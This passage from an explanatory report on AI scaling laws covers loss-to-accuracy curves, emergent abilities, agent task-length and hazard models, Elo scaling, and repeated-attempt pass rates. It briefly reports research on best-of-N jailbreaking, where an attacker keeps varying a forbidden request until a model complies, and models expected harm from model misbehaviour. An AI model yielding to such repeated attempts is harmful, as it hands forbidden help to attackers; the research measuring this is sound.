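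The floor of the loss causes a similar problem, because researchers have to estimate it from a fitted curve. Suppose a forecaster subtracts 1.70. If the true floor is 1.71, the calculated reducible loss never falls below 0.01, and the predicted answer length levels off at 69 tokens. If the true floor is 1.69, the calculated loss reaches zero at a finite amount of compute and the predicted length becomes infinite. At 10²⁶ operations, where the modeled reducible loss is 0.10, it would be very hard to tell from the data which case is true.

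Averaging the loss over questions also introduces error. For a single question with one acceptable answer, e^(−LT) is exact if L is the average loss per token on that answer, because the model's probability for each token already takes the earlier tokens into account. But suppose LT is 0 on half the questions and 10 on the other half. The average is 5, which implies an accuracy of 0.7%, though the model gets about 50%.

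### "Emergent" abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

The step from loss to accuracy became well known through a dispute about abilities that seem to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models alone would not predict it.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the reported jumps came from the scoring. For example, a model might get credit for a sum with a five-digit answer only if all five digits are right. If its chance of getting each digit right rises evenly, from 25% to 50%, 75% and 100%, the expected number of wrong digits falls evenly too, from 3.75 to 2.5, 1.25 and 0. But accuracy rises from 0.1% to 3%, 24% and 100%, and a model with 0.1% accuracy will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

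They tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy seemed to jump at the largest sizes. They then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. On this metric, the models improved smoothly with size. With enough test questions, they also found that even the smallest model's accuracy was above chance.

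BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, showed the same pattern. More than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only when the output matches the target text exactly, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps on purpose. When they gave image classifiers credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, classifiers that had improved smoothly seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

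In the formula above, longer answers make the rise later but not steeper. The rise looks more sudden because more of the flat beginning falls within the range of models tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues left open the possibility that some abilities do appear suddenly, and later work suggests that some do. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On four harder benchmarks, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU, scores stayed near chance until pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. For MMLU and a Chinese exam, they also measured performance with the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and it still began to improve at that loss. The Brier score improved somewhat before then, but they argue that this need not mean progress on the task.

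Chance also affects a metric's shape. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add, using hundreds of random starting points. Models of the same size split into two groups, one that could add longer numbers than it had seen in training and one that mostly failed. The groups were still distinct under a continuous, loss-based metric. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, so a researcher who trains only one model per size may see a jump where the average over many runs is much smoother.

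*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports abrupt switches in behaviour within single training runs, again on a metric based on probabilities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. A forecaster who finds a jump should therefore try a continuous metric first, but it may not reveal an earlier trend.

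### Small errors and long tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the formula for task length to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to 693 steps, but a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points.

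Their main experiment separates carrying out a plan from making one. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

The five largest of the seven models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. Larger models lasted for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

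The error rate per step rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models remained nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but having them reason before answering did. Qwen3 models that reasoned were as accurate at turn 100 with a history full of wrong answers as with a correct one.

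Another test gave models many words at once and measured the largest number of words they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each model's error rate per step were constant, GPT-5 would be right on 99.99% of steps and Gemini on 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step would then produce an 18-fold difference in the number of words.

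Sinha and colleagues regard success on their tasks as necessary but not sufficient for long work, because real tasks offer more choices and more ways to go wrong.

### The half-life of an agent

METR's tasks aren't divided into equal steps, so *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) replaces the error per step with a constant hazard, a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. An agent's success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

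The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the half-life (the 50% horizon), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to the predicted 0.32, given the noise. If horizons double every 131 days, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about 2.2 years after the 50% horizon does, and each additional nine takes another 1.2 years.

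In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted the more general Weibull curve,

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

where λ sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is smaller and rises if k is larger. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans.

This matters most for high reliability. An agent with a two-hour half-life has a 99% horizon of 104 seconds if k = 1, but only about 6 seconds if k = 0.6. METR's S-curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

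A falling curve like this can arise even if the hazard is constant within each task, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. It succeeds at 74% of ten-minute tasks, 61% of 20-minute tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. A constant hazard shared by all tasks and fitted to the ten-minute result would give only 3% at two hours. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025.

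In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) showed that repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, doing a task twice carries the same total risk as doing one task twice as long. If the hazard rises within a task, the longer task is riskier. So the hazard is probably rising if agents succeed on both runs of a task more often than they succeed on a single run of a task twice as long.

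In METR's older data, this test pointed to a rising hazard for all five frontier models. In the newer data, it did so for nine of ten models, but for none when Ruiqi Zhao used only tasks whose length was measured by timing people. The test assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length. A result pointing to a rising hazard could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than human completion times suggest.

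Studies that score individual steps also give mixed results. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of short tasks and 22% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard would give 33%. But the study's ten models averaged 51% on the longer tasks, well above what a constant hazard would give for the average model.

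### Recovery and decisive steps

The formula for task length also assumes that every mistake is final. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from ε to ε(1 − r), and the task length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later repaired about 19% of its faulty steps on tool-use tasks, which would let it complete tasks about 23% longer than if it repaired none. A model that made mistakes at the same rate but repaired 90% of them could complete tasks ten times as long as one that repaired none. Task length can therefore grow much faster than the rate of mistakes per step falls.

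*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, an agent or a tool detected an error, but no response removed it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover from errors and succeed.

Designers can also build correction into the system. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a puzzle of more than a million steps without a mistake by having models vote on each step. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three cuts a 1% error rate to 0.03% and raises the 50% task length from 69 steps to about 2,300. Voting helps little if the models make the same mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues found that it brought only marginal gains on their running-total task.

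In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that perhaps 5 to 10% of tokens are decisive, and that the number of these risky steps grows more slowly than the length of the text. If it grew as the square root of length, the achievable length would grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and doubling it would take about 9 times the compute instead of 87. They infer the slower growth from other studies and haven't fitted it to a benchmark.

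### Win rates and playing strength

In games, the win rate against a fixed opponent corresponds to accuracy, and Elo corresponds to the number of nines. A much stronger player's chance of losing is approximately the opponent's Bradley–Terry strength divided by the player's own, so each additional nine in the win rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires about ten times the strength, or 400 Elo points. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, as studies of several games have found, then strength is a power law in compute.

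The table assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 200 Elo points. Both developers start with the same Elo rating as a reference opponent that never improves, and their compute grows at the rates used earlier.

| Year | Frontier player beats reference | Fixed-budget player beats reference | Frontier player beats fixed-budget player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 96.6% | 94% |
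| 10 | 99.9995% | 99.87% | 99.6% |

The gap between the two players' win rates against the reference opponent shrinks from 11 percentage points to about 0.1. Over the same years, the Elo gap between them grows from 95 to 954 points, and the frontier player's win rate against the other player approaches 100%.

Which result matters depends on the opponent. Fogelson and colleagues note that a cheap smartphone can now defeat the world chess champion, so a stronger engine doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, though it still helps against other engines. Even playing strength may have a limit, however, if players come close to perfect play or nearly every game ends in a draw.

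### Falling error rates and rising stakes

A bounded metric can also become unbounded when its cost changes over time. Fogelson and colleagues consider a model that misbehaves in a fraction ε of cases. This fraction can't exceed 100%, so it is meek. But if models become more capable, each incident may do more harm. If the harm per incident grows by a factor of r a year, the expected harm per case is

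H = ε·r^t

Suppose ε falls with compute in the same way as the reducible loss. For the frontier developer, it then falls by 31% a year, and expected harm grows whenever r is above 1.46. If the harm per incident doubles every year (r = 2), misbehaviour becomes 43 times rarer over ten years, but expected harm grows 24-fold. Scores on a safety benchmark that measures only ε would improve throughout that period.

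These figures are illustrative, since misbehaviour may not fall the way loss does. H depends on the date as well as on compute, so the definition of a meek metric doesn't apply to it directly. The definition does apply if the harm per incident depends on the model's own compute, for instance as C^ρ. Expected harm then scales as C^(ρ−α), which tends to zero if ρ is smaller than α and grows without limit if ρ is larger. If ρ is larger, the frontier developer's models do more expected harm even though they misbehave less often.

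## Training experiments: which curves fit as training compute grows

The formulas for accuracy, nines and task length all assume that loss falls as a power law in compute. Researchers test such assumptions by training a series of models with the same design, data and training method but different numbers of parameters and tokens. They record a metric for each model, fit a curve to the smaller models' results, and check how well it predicts the larger models' results.

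A forecaster learns more from that check than from the fit. Many curves pass close to a few dozen points and differ mainly in their predictions beyond those points. Yet most of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed report no meaningful test of their scaling law.

### Loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) popularized the method in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their models had up to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on up to 23 billion tokens, using up to about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. They fitted a power law with no floor, in which loss falls roughly as C^(−0.05), so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

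Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula, which includes a floor, to more than 400 models:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

When parameters N and tokens D are optimally balanced, the exponent on compute is 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154. Most of the calculations so far use this value.

The exponents 0.05 and 0.154 describe almost the same curve near 10²⁰ operations, because the first applies to the total loss and the second only to the reducible loss, the part above the floor. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss is the exponent of the reducible loss times the reducible share of the total. In the 2025 loss model, the reducible loss at 10²⁰ operations is 0.85 out of 2.55, or a third, and a third of 0.154 is about 0.05. A power law with that exponent and no floor, set to match the model at 10²⁰ operations, stays within 2% of it from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹.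 At 10²⁴ operations the power law gives a loss of 1.61 instead of 1.90, and at 10²⁶ it gives 1.28, far below the model's floor of 1.70.

The height of the floor is still uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered Hoffmann and colleagues' data from a chart and could not reproduce the published fit. Their own fit put the floor at 1.82, which is 0.13 above the published value. That difference is larger than the entire reducible loss the 2025 model gives for 10²⁶ operations.

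Kaplan and Hoffmann also disagreed about how to spend a larger compute budget. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's 2020 results imply using a model about five times as large and about twice as much data, while Hoffmann's 2022 results imply increasing both about threefold. Li and colleagues describe later work that traced most of this disagreement to experimental details, such as how quickly the researchers lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) and which parameters they counted.

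### Why small models mislead

Researchers would like to fit their curves to very small models, which take little compute to train. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that this works only after an unusually thorough search over hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. They fitted the loss formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried four combinations of settings per model size, they saw no scaling law. With 16, the results were still too noisy to fit. With 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

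Larger models are less sensitive to hyperparameter settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a near-best one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger. Careless tuning raises loss most for small models, which makes the curve too steep and overstates how much additional compute helps.

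Even with good tuning, Lourie and colleagues could not extrapolate far. Fits to separate samples of 128 runs agreed closely near the data but gave widely varying floors, and a long extrapolation depends mostly on the floor. For example, they compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the layers that rescale values inside the network. The newer version, pre-norm, had the lower loss at the sizes they tested. The older version, post-norm, eventually overtakes it at larger sizes if each version has its own floor, but not if they share one.

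### Benchmark accuracy from training compute

Most forecasts of benchmark accuracy have taken two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and fit accuracy directly:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. Solving for Q gives exp(−A·C^(−α)), the same lopsided S-curve that follows from the loss on answers of a fixed length. Krajewski and colleagues chose it because it matched their data, and they don't explain why it should hold. They fit A and α separately for each benchmark, so the curve can rise much faster than one derived from the average loss on text.

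The models had up to 17 billion parameters, were trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and were tested on 12 benchmarks. Curves fitted to runs of 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ operations were used to predict the accuracy of runs up to 6.7 times as large. Training compute would take about 16 months to grow that much at a rate of 4.1-fold a year. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The largest average error on any benchmark was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

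A separate comparison in the paper, in which the direct law has a slightly smaller average error, includes three alternatives. One is a "broken" power law, which adds one bend to the curve. The other two are two-step methods, one using a straight line to go from loss to accuracy and the other an S-curve.

| Method | Typical error on the fitted runs | Average error on larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.1 points | 1.5 points |
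| Direct law with a bend | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, straight line | 2.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, S-curve | 1.7 points | 4.7 points |

Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor results of the two-step methods to compounding errors, since any mistake in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

Their law depends on the training data as well as on compute. When they trained the same kind of model on C4, a collection of web text, accuracy on general-knowledge questions still followed the curve, but accuracy on mathematics and code stayed at chance. The law also holds only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs between benchmarks. They fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

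### Is there a formula for every benchmark?

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that no simple formula can cover all benchmarks, because some scores rise steadily as models grow, some stall and some fall. The direct law above can only produce a rising curve, so it cannot fit the scores that fall.

Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores, using 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to one billion parameters. For a new run, the network receives the benchmark scores from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 words of text, and it predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 points. A logistic curve from loss to accuracy, fitted separately to each task, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though they gave it the true later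 loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

The network is given the early scores of the run it is forecasting and the logistic curve isn't, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dropping the formula. A version of the network given only those scores, without loss data, still did better than the logistic curve on nine of the ten benchmarks for which the paper gives separate results. So the early scores account for a good part of the advantage.

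Another difference is that the direct law can predict a model's performance before training starts, whereas the network needs data from the first fifth of the run. Both extrapolate by a similar factor, 6.7 for the direct law and five for the network.

Two further findings support Hu and colleagues' scepticism about general formulas. The logistic curves did about four times worse on model families with different data and designs than on new runs similar to those used to fit them, so a curve fitted to one developer's models may predict another's poorly. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier result that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scale predictably. The direct law's good results come from 12 popular benchmarks on which models of this size already make progress, so a forecaster can't assume that performance on a new benchmark will be as predictable.

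### The price of a flexible curve

Another way to handle irregular curves is to fit a formula flexible enough to follow them, such as a broken power law. On logarithmic axes, this is a series of straight segments joined by smooth bends. Each bend adds three constants, which set its position, its sharpness and the change in slope. The one-bend version in the table has six constants, while the direct law has two.

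*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends this formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. It adds terms for overfitting (when a model memorises its training data instead of learning general patterns) and for how a shortage of one input limits the others. The paper reports that this formula extrapolates considerably more accurately than simpler ones, including in a case where several inputs were ten times as large as in the fitted data. The extra constants are useful because some of the curves change direction. For example, as the learning rate rises, loss first falls and then climbs, which a simple power law cannot reproduce.

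The evidence for curves with a bend is weaker when they relate accuracy to compute alone. In the table, the law with a bend fits the known runs better than the direct law but predicts the larger runs less accurately. Each law is more accurate on six of the 12 individual benchmarks. Hu and colleagues also tested a broken power law, which was more accurate than the logistic curve on only four of the ten benchmarks with separate results.

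Much of the error in extrapolating a curve with a bend arises because the extrapolation continues the last segment, which is fitted to only part of the data. If the points are evenly spaced and equally noisy, the error in a line's slope is about five times as large when the line is fitted only to the last third of the range as when it is fitted to the whole range. If a bend begins beyond the largest model in the data, a flexible formula can't predict it and can only fit it once results from larger models are available.

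### Reinforcement learning

Models that reason at length get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how it scales, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). Their metric is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. They fit this curve:

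R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is a sigmoid when compute is on a logarithmic axis.

The longest run trained a model with eight billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results from the second half. Its ceiling was a pass rate of 0.645, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

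They also tried the kind of power law used for loss, R = A − D/C^B. Fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the ceiling fell to 0.74. The sigmoid gave a ceiling of 0.645 for both ranges.

The two formulas are nearly identical at high compute, where the sigmoid reduces to A − D/C^B with D = (A − R₀)·C_mid^B. Early in training they differ: plotted against the logarithm of compute, the power law flattens from the start, while the measured pass rate first climbs almost in a straight line. To match that straight stretch, the power law needs a small exponent B, which makes it approach its ceiling A so slowly that the ceiling has to lie far above the data. Leaving out the early points reduces the problem. Khatri and colleagues found that the power law recovered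 the right ceiling only when they fitted it to high-compute data alone, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. A forecaster predicting a long run from a short one doesn't have those data.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the sigmoid, because Khatri and colleagues searched for its ceiling only between 0.45 and 0.80, which ruled out 1.0. But the estimated ceiling was well inside those limits and hardly moved when the range of the data changed. The test covered only a doubling of compute, which is a more serious limitation. "Levelled off" describes the run only up to 100,000 hours, and a slow rise could continue beyond that.

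Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best method, so going from 5% to 95% of the total gain takes 19 times the compute. The accuracy curve derived from average loss is far less steep, and the same increase takes about 250 billion times the compute. A developer that scales up reinforcement learning with one model and one method therefore quickly uses up most of the available gain.

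Changing the method can raise the ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer with greater numerical precision, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning and larger batches (more problems per update) also raised it. Both slowed progress at first, so a short experiment would have favoured the settings with the lower ceiling. A larger model passed the eight-billion-parameter model's performance using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

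These results fit poorly with the concept of effective compute, which treats a better algorithm as a multiplier on operations. The old method's fitted curve does not reach 0.61 at any amount of compute, so no finite multiplier can represent the improvement in precision.

### A metric defined in units of compute

Some scores don't follow a simple curve as training compute grows. In StarPilot, a simple shooting game, an agent gets one point for each enemy it destroys and ten for reaching the end of the level. It needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but little extra skill to score 15 or 20, so its score rises unevenly as it trains.

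*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces the score with *intrinsic performance*, the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach that score. If reaching 15 points takes at least 10¹⁵ operations, every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, including one trained with ten times as much compute.

Intrinsic performance is defined to equal training compute for the most efficient agents, so its power-law exponent of exactly 1 is not an experimental finding. The experiments test how performance depends on model size N and the amount of practice E when the balance between them is not optimal. Hilton and colleagues found that a formula much like the loss formulas for language models, with intrinsic performance in place of loss, fits well once the beginning of training is left out. They found this in three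 simple video games, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a task of recognising handwritten digits.

Under this definition, the label "mighty" depends heavily on the metric. As long as more compute keeps improving the score even slightly, intrinsic performance grows in proportion to compute. The gap in intrinsic performance between a frontier developer and a fixed-budget developer then grows exponentially, even if both developers' agents collect 99.9% of the available points.

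Intrinsic performance can't predict scores that no agent has reached, because nobody knows how much compute they take. Hilton and colleagues therefore looked for ordinary metrics that follow smooth curves. In CoinRun, a game in which the agent either collects a coin or fails, the ratio of failures to successes fell as a power of compute, with exponents of 0.40 in the easy version and 0.48 in the hard one. This makes the success rate a sigmoid function of the logarithm of compute. Once failures are rare, cutting the failure rate tenfold takes about 320 times the compute in the easy version and 120 times in the hard one. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo fit a smooth curve well at first, but fell below it at high ratings. They suspect that their family of models has a maximum rating.

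### Playing strength in board games

Board games are useful for testing unbounded metrics because researchers can compare trained players with perfect play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a model learns by playing against itself and searching through possible moves. For each board size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, he took the strongest player at each level of compute.

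On every board, Elo stayed at the level of random play at first, then rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and levelled off at perfect play. Jones says that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of its games. A slope of 500 points implies a win rate of 70%, and exactly two thirds would correspond to 400 points.

He offers a toy model for the two-thirds figure, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the player with the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two thirds of the time. In this model, Bradley–Terry strength is proportional to compute.

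Jones also varied the difficulty of the task, which few scaling studies do. Performance still leveled off at perfect play on larger boards, but each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed to get there by seven. The slope stayed the same. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and did so more accurately as he added more board sizes.

The slope differs between games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to get five pieces in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. In both games, playing strength grew as C^0.55, where C is training compute, or 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. A player trained with twice its opponent's compute wins 59% of their games. Converted to the same terms, Jones's exponent for Hex is about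 1.3. Neumann and Gros don't know why it is so much higher, though the games differ and Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider.

They also found that a network's loss on positions labelled by a perfect solver was a poor guide to how playing strength scaled. For these players, a forecaster could not have predicted loss from compute and then performance from loss.

Players in all three games eventually reached perfect play, so Elo within each game is bounded and therefore meek. The log-linear rise still describes competition between players who are both well short of perfect.

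A log-linear curve can also end before perfect play. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in Checkers and in Oware, a game of moving seeds around a board, Elo first rose with network size and then fell. Perfect play does not explain the fall in Oware, because players trained with different settings reached higher ratings. In both games, many different lines of play lead to the same small set of final positions, which therefore appear unusually often in training. The largest networks became better at these late positions and worse at the early ones that decide the game. The study varied network size rather than total compute. A developer could keep the smaller, stronger network, but the rising part of the curve gave no sign that Elo would later fall.

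### How the fitting method changes the law

Two researchers with the same training runs can still obtain different laws. Li and colleagues tested this by refitting the loss formula to their own models and to data from two other studies, changing one decision at a time. Almost every decision mattered:

- **Range of sizes.** Leaving out the models with more than about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted best size for a large model.
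- **Balance of data and parameters.** When they used only models with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fit recommended fewer than 18 for large budgets. With only models above 22, it recommended more than 22.
- **Learning rate.** Using one learning rate for all sizes, instead of finding the best for each, changed the results dramatically.
- **Starting values.** A fitting program begins with a guess for each constant and improves it step by step. Different guesses led to different final answers, which suggests that the program often stopped at a solution that was only locally the best.

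The result for tokens per parameter is the most worrying for a forecaster, because the fit reproduced whatever the choice of experiments had implied. The common shortcut of fitting a straight line to the logarithms of both variables also causes trouble, because it gives too much weight to errors in small values.

The two recent studies disagree about how much it matters whether the parameter count includes the parameters that represent individual tokens. On one dataset, Li and colleagues found that leaving them out changed the law substantially, and more so at larger scales. Lourie and colleagues compared six ways of counting parameters and found little difference, perhaps because they tuned their models much more thoroughly.

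Readers often can't check these decisions. Only 28 of the 51 papers in the survey describe how they fitted the curve, and 19 provide the code for their analysis.

### From the experiments to frontier models

The largest models in Krajewski and colleagues' study took about 4 × 10²² operations to train. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is 2,500 times larger, while their tests covered a factor of 6.7 in compute. The board-game experiments were even smaller. Jones's largest runs used about 10¹⁷ operations.

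How much this distance matters depends on the metric, because a law that is accurate enough for a bounded metric can be too rough for an unbounded one derived from it. Suppose a model reaches 50% accuracy at 6 × 10²¹ operations and the direct law holds, but the exponent α could be either 0.20 or 0.25. At 4 × 10²² operations, the two values predict 62% and 65% accuracy. That difference is not much larger than the law's average error, so it would be hard to tell from the experiment which value is right. At 10²⁶ operations, they predict 91% and 94%, a gap hardly larger than before. But the error rates are 9.4% and 5.9%, and if task length is inversely proportional to the error rate, the predicted lengths differ by a factor of 1.6.

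A controlled experiment also measures the effect of training compute with one method and one mixture of data, both of which frontier developers keep changing. Forecasting in effective compute therefore requires assuming that better methods move a model along the same curve. Krajewski and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining and note that later training can change how accuracy scales. Khatri and colleagues studied later training but kept the pretrained model fixed. Neither experiment shows how performance grows when a developer scales up pretraining and later training together, and Khatri and colleagues leave a scaling law covering both to future work.

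Finally, small experiments can only use benchmarks on which small models make some progress. If an ability appears only above 10²³ operations, every model in Krajewski and colleagues' study would score at chance on tests of it, leaving no curve to extrapolate.

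## Inference experiments: which curves fit as compute per task grows

In inference experiments, researchers give a trained model increasing amounts of compute per task and record how its score changes. Training experiments instead vary the compute used to train the model and keep the way people use it fixed.

Besides reasoning for longer or making more attempts, a model can search by extending a tree of possible moves or partial solutions and keeping the promising branches. With tools, it can also write a program, run it and fix any errors. Independent attempts run in parallel, while longer reasoning and tool use are serial because each step builds on the ones before.

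A language model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations to write a 10,000-token answer. If training the model took 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, it used as much compute as about 600 million such answers. If the model makes a thousand attempts of that length per task, total inference compute exceeds training compute after about 600,000 tasks.

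### Repeated attempts

In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues found that success on mathematics and coding problems follows a regular curve as the number of attempts, k, grows:

−log(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

The positive constants a and b depend on the model and the benchmark. Solving for the pass rate gives exp(−a·k^(−b)), an exponentiated power law. Once a model solves most problems, a·k^(−b) nearly equals the share it leaves unsolved, so that share falls by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in attempts. Hughes and colleagues found the same law for jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps varying a forbidden request until the model complies. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the same form to accuracy, with training compute in place of k.

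The power law doesn't hold for any single problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall on 128 mathematics problems and 159 jailbreaking prompts in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The power law appears only in the average across problems, and it comes from the mixture of easy and hard ones.

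Suppose a model has a 1 in 10 chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a benchmark, a 1 in 100 chance for each problem in another quarter, a 1 in 1,000 chance for each problem in another eighth, and so on. The table gives the chance that a problem is still unsolved.

| Attempts | 1-in-10 problem | 1-in-100 problem | 1-in-1,000 problem | Average over the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
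| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 8% |

Each kind of problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost always solved within about two rows. The average only halves from row to row because there is always a harder group that the model has barely started to solve. Halving with each tenfold increase is a power law with b = log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30.

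Schaeffer and colleagues prove the general version. For large k, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with success chance p behaves like p^(b−1) near p = 0. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A smaller b means more very hard problems. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1).

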